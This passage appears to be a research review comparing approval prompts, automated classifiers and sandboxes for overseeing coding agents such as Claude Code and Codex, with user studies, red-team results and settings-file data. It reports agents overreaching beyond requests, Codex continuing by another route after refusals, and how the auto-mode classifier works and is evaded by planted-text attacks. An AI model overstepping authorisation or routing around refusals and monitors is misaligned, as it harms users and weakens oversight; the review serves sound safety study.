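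The timing of prompts matters as well. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for placing checks between the extremes of asking after every step and asking only at the end. The method estimates how likely each step is to go wrong and how long it takes to check the work, find a mistake and redo the steps after it. It then picks the checkpoints that minimise total expected time. In a five-step example where the first two steps are the least reliable, it checks after the second and third steps and runs the last two without a check between them.

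In one experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Checking partway cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it. It saved about 29% of the time on tasks where the agent made an early mistake, but added 4.5% when the mistake came late, because the earlier checks had found nothing.

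This supports asking early and about a batch of steps, but it isn't evidence that people stop harmful actions. Participants repaired mistakes after the agent had made them, which doesn't help when an action can't be undone, such as sending an email. Zhou and colleagues used checking at the end as their baseline and did not test the usual conservative default of asking before each action. In their preliminary interviews, though, one person said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

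### Explaining the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%

The difference between the two catch rates matters most when the alternative to prompts is bypass mode. At the earlier figures of 10 cents per prompt and one harmful action in 1,000, prompting a user who catches 59.6% of harmful actions is worthwhile if the possible loss exceeds about $170. For a user who catches 13.6%, the threshold is about $735. The auto mode classifier, at the earlier figure of 83%, would catch more than either user, assuming it reviews the same kinds of action as they do.

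The number of prompts explains little of the gap. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands, still more than 40 points below Yan's 59.6%. Fewer prompts didn't help in Yan's experiment either, where people who saw 10 prompts blocked slightly less overreach than people who saw 18. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of prompts, because the model had also removed most of the harmless ones and participants knew that it prompted them when it was uncertain. Sessions of 18 prompts are also too short to show what happens after 50 prompts or several weeks.

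The rarity of harmful requests could matter more. Anthropic's testers each saw one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of ordinary prompts. In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to distrust the assistant. Supervising it was also their only job, whereas Anthropic's testers were taking part in a coding study and may have seen the prompts as interruptions. Neither experiment varied how rare the harmful requests were or what else people had to do, so the results don't show how much of the gap these differences explain.

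Wording is another plausible cause. People with no technical knowledge can understand "Read your private messages", but even a programmer may have to work out what a command does. Hossain and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of wording. They varied the screen while keeping the mix of requests the same, and the catch rate rose by 31 points. But their screens differed in both wording and how much information they gave. Even the simplest one used a short description, so they did not test a raw command against a plain sentence.

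Expertise ought to have produced the opposite result, because Anthropic's participants should have recognised a dangerous command more easily than Yan's. Anthropic calls them professional testers, and a chart caption that Willison quotes calls them developers. But expertise may also make people overconfident. Akhawe and Felt found that Linux users, whom they took to be more technical, clicked through 35% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. The pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings, and no experiment has given the same prompts to developers and to people outside software, so the effect of expertise here remains unknown.

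The clearest evidence concerns the type of harm, because Yan's participants faced several types in one session. Among people asked to approve every action, only 12% refused to let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, while 79% refused to let it post publicly that they were travelling. This 67-point difference, among the same people reading the same style of prompt, is larger than the whole gap between the two experiments. The average catch rate depends heavily on which seven actions Yan wrote. Without the airport call, it would have been 68% instead of 59.6%.

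Most of the actions people refused involved their own money, privacy or reputation. Someone can turn down a lounge pass because they don't want one, without noticing that they never asked for it. To refuse a destructive command in a workspace that isn't theirs, a tester has to understand the command and care about somebody else's files. Yan's figure therefore reflects people's preferences as well as their vigilance, and it shouldn't make anyone more confident that users will catch a dangerous shell command.

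If type of harm and wording explain most of the gap, a vendor should ask for approval only for purchases, messages and public posts, describe these actions in plain language, and rely on other safeguards for shell commands. People can judge such requests, but not reliably. One person in five let the assistant post publicly that they were going away, even though this was the action people refused most often.

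## Permission records from coding agents in use

Logs from coding agents show how often people approve prompts in their own work, but not how often they should have refused.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August it reported 97%, so refusals had fallen from seven in 100 to three. The company did not explain the change. Newer models may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have become more careless. Users who moved to auto mode in the meantime stopped seeing most prompts, so the two figures probably cover different people.

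Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users approve by reflex. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch. That may well be right, but the approval rate is poor evidence for it.

### What an approval rate can show

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is harmful, and compare four people who each answer 1,000 prompts.

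| What the person does | Approval rate | Chance of stopping the harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses only the harmful action | 99.9% | 100% |
| Refuses 30 prompts at random | 97% | 3% |
| Refuses the harmful action and 29 unhelpful ones | 97% | 100% |

The perfect reviewer in the second row approves more prompts than Claude Code's users do. The last two people have the same approval rate, although one ignores the content of the prompts and the other catches every harmful action. An approval rate of 97% would be alarming only if harmful actions were common. If one in ten actions were harmful, people who refused 3% of prompts could be stopping at most 30% of the harmful ones.

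Automated reviewers don't get tired, so their decisions give some indication of how often an attentive person would approve an agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran in a sandbox without review. A second model reviewed the other 720, all of which would have produced prompts under manual approval, and denied seven. If those seven denials were correct and nothing harmful got through, a perfect human reviewer would have approved 99% of the prompts. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, slightly more than the 3% that Claude Code's users refuse.

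These products send different kinds of actions for review, and some blocks are presumably mistaken, so the figures don't measure the true rate of harm. They do show that a reviewer can look at every request and still approve nearly all of them.

Some human refusals stop real overreach. Anthropic collected 52 overeager actions to test auto mode, some of them from sessions in which an employee had denied the action. But its overall rates don't separate such refusals from those of people who just wanted a different command.

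Only Anthropic appears to have published a human approval rate from real use. OpenAI and Cursor give rates for their automated reviewers, and academic papers such as *Let the Agent Do It?* cite Anthropic's 93%. The figure therefore depends on one company's records, and Anthropic has not said how many prompts it counted.

### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, 13 times the rate at which they refuse individual prompts. This difference shows that users don't agree to whatever the agent proposes. They seem to pay attention to a single readable proposal at the start of a job, and perhaps less to each of the many shell commands that follow.

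People can reject an agent's plan because they think it is poor, even if they don't think it is dangerous. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026), which tests a planning feature for spreadsheet agents, describes plan review as a way to catch an agent's wrong assumptions early. A user would have good reason to reject a plan that puts a new function in the wrong file, even though carrying it out would do no lasting damage.

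Rejecting 39% of plans doesn't look unusual, because independent records suggest that developers object to agents' work about that often anyway. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose developers had chosen to log their work with agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after roughly 46% of their requests to the agent, mostly by correcting it or reporting that something had failed. That figure is uncertain because a model classified the replies, and developers who publish their logs may not be typical.

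Users can object often and still miss dangers. They pushed back about equally often whether the agent had written all of the committed code or none of it. Yet where the agent had written nearly all of the code, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written everything. Users evidently corrected the problems they could see, and a flaw is easy to miss when the program still works.

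The length of a plan could also explain much of the contrast. If users object to 3% of individual steps, and each objection is independent of the others, they will object to something in about 39% of 16-step plans, even if they examine each step no more carefully than they would a prompt. Approving a plan also makes later refusals less likely, because the commands that follow carry out what the user already agreed to.

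The contrast is therefore good evidence that users care what agents do, though it is weak evidence about how many dangerous commands they miss. It also suggests that vendors should ask for users' judgement early, when they are willing to give it. But a plan to "remove old branches" may not list them, so a careful reader could approve it without learning that one holds a colleague's unmerged work.

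### How users escape the prompts

Settings files show more directly that people dislike prompts. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by hand by June 2026. Some rules allowed any shell command. Many others allowed every command that starts an interpreter, a program that runs scripts in a language such as Python. Such a rule permits almost anything, because a Python script can delete files, send data to another computer or run any shell command.

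Anthropic reports that 5% had a rule for any shell command and another 43% had an interpreter rule, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. The share of users with a very broad rule would be 48% on the first reading, which is almost everyone who wrote a rule, and about 24% on the second.

In January, the security company UpGuard (2026) published an analysis of 18,470 Claude Code settings files that developers had left in public repositories. Of these files, 14.5% allowed the agent to run any Python script, 14.4% allowed it to run any JavaScript script through Node.js, and 22.2% allowed it to use the command that deletes files. Only 1.1% contained any deny rule.

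These files come from individual projects, and a developer may have several, so the percentages aren't comparable with Anthropic's. Developers normally keep such files out of shared repositories, so those who publish them may be less careful than average. These developers may also keep their deny rules elsewhere. Still, broad rules existed well before Anthropic's count.

Some users end up with these rules without trying to avoid permission prompts. UpGuard explains that Claude Code offers to save a rule when a user keeps approving similar commands, and that the rule may allow a command with any inputs. Someone who has approved three downloads from a documentation site could end up allowing downloads from anywhere.

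Anthropic also found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command. This figure includes anyone who had done either even once. It would also count a user who silenced prompts for a harmless test command the same as one who switched off review altogether.

More worryingly, 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Heavy users contribute more sessions, so the share of people who work this way could be well below a quarter. Some of the sessions may have run in isolated containers, where Anthropic recommends the mode. Others presumably ran on ordinary laptops, with access to everything the user could reach.

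OpenAI has seen the same habits among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal Codex users allowed every command beginning with "python". One settings file always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with checks turned off.

### Whether a strict default makes people less safe

Trębacz and colleagues argue that this friction harms security. Users who get too many prompts switch to Full Access, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. A more moderate default might keep some form of review in place. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also concludes that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Of its 290 reports of file damage, 80 involved automatically approved actions.

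Bypass mode limits how many harmful actions manual approval can stop. Suppose that harmful actions are equally common in all sessions, and that 25% of sessions run in bypass mode while the rest use manual approval. Even if users caught every harmful action in the manual sessions, they would stop only 75% of the total. If they caught 59.6%, as in Yan's experiment, they would stop about 45% of the total. If everyone used automated review with the 83% catch rate given earlier, it would stop more harmful actions than perfect human reviewers could in this example.

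But some people would still choose bypass mode. If a tenth of sessions stayed in that mode and the rest used automated review, the overall catch rate would be about 75%, which is well above 45% but no longer higher than the rate with perfect reviewers.

Changing the default may also do little for people who already bypass permission checks. Anthropic's August change mainly affected users who had never set a default, many of whom were still approving actions manually, while users who had made bypass mode their default could keep it. For existing users, the concern that frequent prompts lead people to bypass checks is therefore a better reason to offer automated review than to make it the default. The case for changing the default is stronger for new users, who may never develop the habit of bypassing checks if they start with fewer interruptions.

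Defenders of strict defaults can reply that many people never loosen them. According to Anthropic's figures, 38% of users had neither used bypass mode nor clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and about half had not written an allow rule for shell commands. A prompt at least gives these people a chance to stop a harmful command, and some of them probably read the prompt.

How much protection the 38% get depends on their catch rate and how much they use the agent. People who rarely use an agent have less reason to silence its prompts, so this group may account for a much smaller share of all actions. Many of them may also be new, since Anthropic found that users approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. They may need protection most but also be least able to judge a shell command.

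When Anthropic introduced auto mode, it conceded that the mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully checked every action. It was mainly meant for people who skipped permissions altogether. Five months later, Anthropic made it the default for both groups. To justify that on safety grounds, the company needed evidence that careful users were rare or that the classifier outperformed them too. A 97% approval rate can't establish either, so most of the evidence has to come from its experiment with 1,053 testers.

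A vendor could also keep manual approval and make it harder for users to bypass by accident. It could offer to allow one particular script instead of every Python script, or let a permission expire at the end of the session. Auto mode already ignores rules broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code, but those rules stay in the settings file and apply again when the user returns to manual approval. A user with a blanket Python rule therefore gets less review of Python commands under manual approval than in auto mode.

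### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic has also compared harm in real sessions under the two kinds of review. In May and June 2026, it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and, separately, for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting an easily recoverable scratch file scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on) scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

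Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Anthropic found a gap in the same direction at every severity level it tested. It did not publish the number of sessions in either group, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the gap might be due to chance.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show which mode produced more harm overall. If Anthropic had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manually approved sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions, then at the reported rates 63 of the manual sessions and 72 of the auto mode sessions would contain serious unrequested harm. Auto mode would be slightly worse per session, despite its lower percentage. The same is true whenever the pipeline flags auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

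Such a difference in flagging is possible. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default, so more may happen in each session. The pipeline might also flag a session over a dangerous action that the agent attempted but the classifier blocked. Such sessions would lower the percentage for auto mode without reducing the number of harmful actions that got through. But if the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions less often, its true advantage would be larger than the published one.

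The model's grading may also have favoured auto mode. Under manual approval, a user can authorise a deletion by clicking a button. In auto mode, the classifier checks the user's messages for authorisation, and if it blocks a deletion, the user may have to write "yes, delete those rows". The grader could therefore count the same deletion as explicitly requested in auto mode but not under manual approval. Anthropic doesn't say whether an approval click counted as a request. If the grader resembled the classifier, it might also miss harmful actions that the classifier had allowed.

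The two groups of users also differed, because auto mode was still opt-in. People who chose it may have been more experienced, or may have kept it for safer work. Vorwerck describes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who uses auto mode for most tasks but switches it off and checks each action himself when working on production infrastructure. Anthropic advises its customers to do the same. Users who follow this advice put their most dangerous work in the manually approved group.

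Suppose, as an invented example, that serious unrequested harm occurs in 10% of flagged sessions involving production systems and in 1% of the others, in both modes. The difference in work between the modes would then account for Anthropic's whole result if 59% of the manual sessions involved production systems, compared with 16% of the auto mode sessions. That is a big difference to attribute to users' choice of mode alone, so auto mode may well have prevented some of the harm, though probably less than one would infer from the raw percentages.

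## Tests of automated review and sandboxes

The flagged-session comparison suggests that automated review can replace approval prompts without causing more harm. Tests with known answers show which harmful actions the reviewer misses, which the comparison does not. Sandboxes, the other possible replacement, require a different assessment because they limit the damage an agent can do and don't judge its actions.

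### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It applies the user's own rules first, so most actions that match an allow or deny rule are run or blocked at once. It then lets the agent read files and edit most files in its working folder without review, because the user can inspect and reverse such edits with version control. The classifier reviews the rest, which according to Anthropic is mainly shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

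The classifier first runs a fast check that outputs only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the action passes, it runs. Otherwise the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides. Most actions pass the first check, so the slower one adds little time and expense.

For both checks, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to justify an action. It also doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, where an attacker might have planted instructions. When Anthropic included the explanations and output, the classifier did worse on the company's test of overreach. A separate filter scans the output for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

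Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", a request Anthropic took from its own incident log. The agent lists the branches, which changes nothing and needs no review. It then picks out those whose names fit a pattern and issues a command to delete them from the shared server. The first check should flag this command because the deletion is destructive and the user named no branch. The second check must decide whether the request authorised the deletion. Anthropic expects it to block the command, since the user may have meant only the local copies. The classifier must decide without knowing which branches hold unmerged work, because it doesn't see command output, including the agent's list of branches.

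After the block, the agent receives a reason, often just the name of the rule it broke, and looks for a safer route. It might try deleting merged branches from the laptop instead. The classifier could block that too, because Anthropic tells it that "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise a batch deletion. If the agent asks the user, a reply of "you can delete branches" probably wouldn't be enough, because Anthropic requires an approval to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, in this case the particular branches. Such an approval normally covers one action. If repeated blocks bring back the prompts, auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

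Some users could skip all of this without meaning to. Auto mode ignores some broad allow rules, but Anthropic's list of them doesn't include a rule that allows every git command. A user with that rule would probably get no review of the deletion.

### Anthropic's March tests

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work with Claude Code, the 52 real cases of overreach, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send sensitive data to outsiders.

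| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overreach missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes nearly all the false blocks but also lets through more overreach. With the values used earlier ($1 per false block and one harmful action in 1,000), avoiding those false blocks saves about 8 cents per action. The extra misses cost more than that once a harmful action does more than about $780 of damage. A vendor might therefore do better to use the strict first check alone when mistakes are that expensive.

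A miss rate of 17% in 52 cases means about nine misses. With so few cases, the 95% Wilson interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 70% to 91%. The earlier cost comparison used 83%. With $50,000 at stake, the catch rate a person needs to justify the prompts could also be anywhere from 70% to 91%.

That range accounts only for chance variation. The cases include only overreach that somebody refused or flagged, so they leave out any that went unnoticed. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the first check and to choose what the classifier receives, so the classifier may do worse on new ones. The figure for data leaks is more precise, with a range of about 4% to 7%, but real leaks may not resemble the synthetic ones.

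In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), which doesn't clearly authorise overwriting the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

The agent usually finds another way to continue after a false block, but false blocks make it hard to tell how much good the classifier does in ordinary use. Anthropic cites the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that auto mode was useful. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, however, false blocks alone would produce that figure if sessions averaged about 26 tool calls.

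### From March to August

In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was arguably a step back for careful reviewers, yet in August it reported that the mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure. Both can be true because Anthropic compared auto mode with a careful person in March and an average one in August. The classifier had also improved. For example, it now receives a report on uncommitted work before a command that would discard that work, and Anthropic designed it never to approve certain data leaks, even if the user asks. But the August announcement includes no new result for the 52 real cases and no test of people known to review carefully. Anthropic has published nothing that overturns its March view for those people.

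### Vague requests

Outside researchers published a much worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), less than two weeks after auto mode launched. They wrote 128 requests for operations work, such as clearing out old files. Each made the user's aim clear but left open the exact target, the extent of the change or the risk. Claude Code responded with 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorised ones, partly because more than a third of all the actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode does not review.

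The classifier also performed badly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised actions and 31.9% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a block did not indicate that an action was unauthorised.

Ji and colleagues chose hard requests on purpose, and they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17%. They had to decide what each vague request authorised, and reasonable people might disagree with some of those decisions. They also tested the early preview version, and they don't report how well people would have judged the same actions. Still, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) describes vague instructions as common in operations work, and it found that various agents and models overstep them.

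How often an agent exceeds its authorisation can depend as much on the wording of the request as on the reviewer. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the request spelled out what the user authorised. Claude Code overreached in 17.1% of cases when the request left this out and in none when it was included. Asking users about limits at the start of a job might therefore prevent much of the overreach that a reviewer would otherwise have to catch. The finding also means that tests with carefully worded requests will make agents look safer than they are in normal use.

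### Deliberate attacks

Auto mode has done better against planted instructions and synthetic attacks than against vague requests. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a two-week pilot campaign that the safety organisation ran against it. After Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The fixes also seem to work on unfamiliar attacks. Among test attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

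Anthropic also commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try to hijack agents through planted text. The company ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. In bypass mode, which has no automated review, an average of 0.09% of attempts against the latest Claude models succeeded, or less than one in 720. The results are good evidence that the models resist this kind of attack, but little evidence of how much automated review adds.

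The same test offers better evidence for automated review in Codex. Attacks on OpenAI's model succeeded 19.03% of the time in Full Access mode and 5.83% with automated review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer, so the current figure may differ.

Even with zero observed successes, the true success rate could be as high as about 4% if only the 72 scenarios count as independent, because running one scenario ten times reveals less than running ten different ones. The attacks were built to work on an older Claude model, but a determined attacker would adapt to the current one. Within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement, an independent researcher reported successful attacks on auto mode in a small number of trials, as Willison (2026) noted in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

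### Reviewing what a command does

Auto mode's classifier judges a command mostly from its text and the user's messages, but the text may not reveal what the command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that instead runs each command in a sandbox, then gives a reviewing model a short report of what changed. If the reviewer blocks the command, the system restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

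They compared it with auto mode on 682 tasks in which carrying out the request in the obvious way would do harm.

| | Tasks that ended in harm | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| Trial run before review, in Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% |
| Trial run before review, in the test's own agent program | 6.7% | 48.6% |

Auto mode caused a quarter less harm than no approval but finished fewer tasks. Some of both differences may come from the software around the model, because only auto mode, of the two, ran in Claude Code. The two Claude Code rows make a fairer comparison, since only the approval step changed. In that comparison, the trial run cut harm by about a third without reducing the number of tasks completed.

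These figures don't describe auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because the agent and the reviewer were other companies' models. Wu and colleagues also ran each task only once and were testing their own invention. But their second set of tasks helps explain the improvement. It paired each dangerous command with an identical one that started harmless code. Without the report, a reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless commands. With the report, it blocked 1% and also missed fewer of the harmful ones. Better information reduced both kinds of error, whereas making a reviewer stricter usually means it misses fewer harmful commands but blocks more harmless ones.

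A trial run is safe only if its effects stay in the sandbox. Restoring a folder doesn't take back a message or password that has already been sent, so Wu and colleagues switched off network access.

### How sandboxes limit damage

A sandbox can also replace permission prompts without any reviewer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that a sandbox needs two boundaries, one around the files an agent can change and one around the servers it can reach. With open network access, a hijacked agent could send out private files, and with free access to the computer's files, it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network. The operating system enforces both boundaries on the agent's commands and any programs they start. Enforcement doesn't depend on working out what the user meant, so the boundaries hold whether the agent has misread a request or is following an attacker's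 instructions.

In Claude Code's sandbox, the agent can read files and write inside its workspace, but it can't use the network unless someone permits it. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, but doesn't say how it measured this. At that rate, someone who used to answer 100 prompts a day would answer 16. Those 16 are probably more worth reading than the other 84, since many will concern attempts to leave the sandbox. But 16 may still be too many, because the students in the app-permission experiment began ignoring warnings when they saw only about five a day.

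OpenAI's Codex runs in a sandbox by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it can edit files and run commands in its workspace without asking, but it has no network access and needs approval to go beyond these limits. The folder that holds a repository's git history is read-only. For a project without version control, Codex recommends read-only access, presumably because the user couldn't easily undo its edits.

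These defaults would stop the branch deletion without any judgement about what "old" means. Codex could list the local branches freely, but it would have to ask before deleting one, which changes the protected git folder, or deleting one from the server, which needs the network. The sandbox guarantees only that Codex asks, and the user would still have to work out whether to say yes.

Users can have Codex's automated reviewer answer such questions instead. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions then stop for a person about 200 times less often than under manual approval. The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach, but in other tests people and AI systems found ways to mislead it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* warns that the reviewer should complement good sandbox design, not replace it. OpenAI uses the reviewer for its own staff and also requires the sandbox, with a list of permitted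 network destinations and a check on unfamiliar ones.

Anthropic gives similar advice, describing automated review as a layer inside a sandbox and "not a substitute for one". But the two are independent settings in Claude Code, so a session can run in auto mode without a sandbox. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, new users got automated review but not necessarily the sandbox that Anthropic says should surround it.

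### What a sandbox can't cover

A sandbox doesn't protect anything the agent has permission to change. If the workspace holds the only copy of a thesis, an agent can still ruin it. A sandbox may also cover less of the agent than users expect. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands but not the agent's file tools or its connections to outside services, which run directly on the user's computer. Running the whole program in a container or virtual machine isolates those too, but takes more setup.

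Network limits have another weakness, because an agent allowed to reach a server can usually take any action available to it there. Anthropic describes two incidents, one in an internal exercise, in which data left through a permitted route. In both, the request looked like something the user wanted, so the model's own defences had nothing unusual to detect.

Email, payments and shared systems are the hardest cases for sandboxes. An agent that books a flight has to connect to the airline and use a card, so a wrong booking affects the airline's records and the user's bank account, which are outside the sandbox. Blocking the connection stops the agent from doing the job, while allowing it doesn't prevent the agent from booking the wrong flight. A sandbox also can't distinguish a routine email to a colleague from one that attaches the wrong customer's records.

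Codex prompts the user before some of these actions. It always asks before an action that a connected app labels destructive, so the protection depends on the app's developer having labelled it correctly. Limits on the account itself are more dependable. For example, a company could give an agent a card with a $50 limit or an email account that can save drafts but not send them. Anthropic similarly says that an agent that can only read a database is safe to use far more widely than one that can also write to it.

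### Which replacement suits which task

The case for letting agents act without approval by default is strongest when the work can stay in a sandbox and the files are backed up. Examples include writing and testing code, converting documents and analysing a copy of some data. The worst outcome is a ruined workspace that the user can restore, so people can accept the risk without knowing how often the classifier catches harmful actions. Approval prompts would mostly interrupt people over actions they can reverse.

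Many coding jobs also require the agent to leave the sandbox sometimes, to install a package or push code to its own branch. Automated review is a reasonable default for these steps. Even the low end of its range in the March test, 70%, is higher than the 13.6% and 59.6% that people caught in the two experiments, though the actions were different. Combining automated review with a sandbox is still better, because the sandbox should prevent some of the damage when the classifier is wrong.

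Neither automated review nor a sandbox is good enough for vague requests that affect production or shared systems. The classifier did no better than chance on the requests that Ji and colleagues wrote, and the agent can't do the work unless the sandbox gives it access to those systems. The agent should therefore ask which branches or servers the user means before it changes anything. The classifier could then check later actions against a definite answer.

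Purchases, messages and public posts should stay opt-in or need approval, unless the account has limits that keep the harm from a mistake small. The published tests of auto mode mostly concern code and computer systems, and don't measure how well a classifier can predict whether somebody wants a particular flight or would be embarrassed by a particular email. Yan's participants could judge such actions with some success when they read plain-language descriptions of them, but they were judging their own preferences, which a classifier has to infer.

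In October, Anthropic made auto mode the default in most of its Claude apps, which goes beyond its published evidence. The company notes that the data in its August announcement are specifically for Claude Code. People use the other apps for a wider range of work, including tasks that involve email and other connected accounts, where a sandbox helps least.

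## Interviews and surveys on when users want to be asked

Critics who call conservative defaults paternalistic usually assume that people want their agents to do more without asking than the defaults allow. In surveys and interviews, people seem comfortable letting agents do low-risk work, such as reading files, without asking. But most say they want to give approval before an agent spends their money or answers their messages.

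### What software practitioners grant and refuse

*Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners in mid-2026 and then surveyed 115. Eight of the 115 said they hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, so they skipped the permission questions. The other 107 ticked the statements that applied to them.

| Kind of request | Response | Share of 107 |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
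| Work in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with clear limits | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
| Anything that doesn't fit the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Administrator (root) access | Would never grant | 56.1% |
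| Deletion | Would never grant | 23.4% |

These answers don't show how many prompts people would be willing to give up, because someone who readily grants a request may still want to see it first. In response to a more relevant statement, only 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time, which is roughly how manual approval works. Almost as many, 20.6%, said they approve requests by default. At least 57% chose neither statement, so there is little sign of a majority for either extreme.

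The respondents were volunteers, many of them recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about permissions may be overrepresented. Other developers feel differently about deletion, since 22.2% of the public settings files that UpGuard examined let Claude Code delete files without asking.

### Habit, deadlines and repeated approval

Practitioners look more closely at risky or unexpected requests. Of the 107 practitioners, 76.6% said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Familiarity has the opposite effect, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" once the requests began to look alike. Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, described reading nothing, checking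 that the result ran, and shipping it.

People also seem to overrate their own attention. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. At least 24 of the 107 respondents therefore said they pay close attention but did not say they read requests carefully. Some of them may check only the file name, as 31.8% of respondents said they do, which can be sensible when the risk depends on which file the agent changes.

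The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a product shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. Suppose a developer approves 40 package installations during a rushed week. A tool that learns from those clicks might install an unfamiliar package the next month without asking, even though the developer never decided to allow that. The warning also undercuts one argument for turning features on by default, because a high approval rate is weak evidence that users want their agents to act alone.

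### What an agent may do and what the user meant

Interviewees often objected to actions they had technically allowed. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. The agent broke no permission rule, because allow rules and sandboxes set where an agent may act and don't record that the user meant only one project.

The same gap affects refusals. After another interviewee refused several of Codex's requests, Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new route respected the refusals. The researchers suggest letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or a whole approach. For instance, refusing to let an agent open a password file doesn't tell it whether it may get the password some other way.

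A user may want an agent to choose its own methods without wanting it to expand the task, which complicates the charge that conservative defaults are paternalistic. Fewer prompts would give the agent more freedom over its methods, but could easily lead it to do more than the user wanted.

### What the public says about buying and sending

On 7 April 2026, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how much they would be comfortable letting a shopping agent spend without their final approval. Fifty-six percent wouldn't let AI shop for them at all, and another 24% would want to approve every transaction. Only 10% would allow purchases above $25 without approval.

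People are almost as wary about messages. In a late-June YouGov poll of 1,126 US adult citizens, 28% said they would definitely or probably let AI handle and reply to their calls and messages without human oversight.

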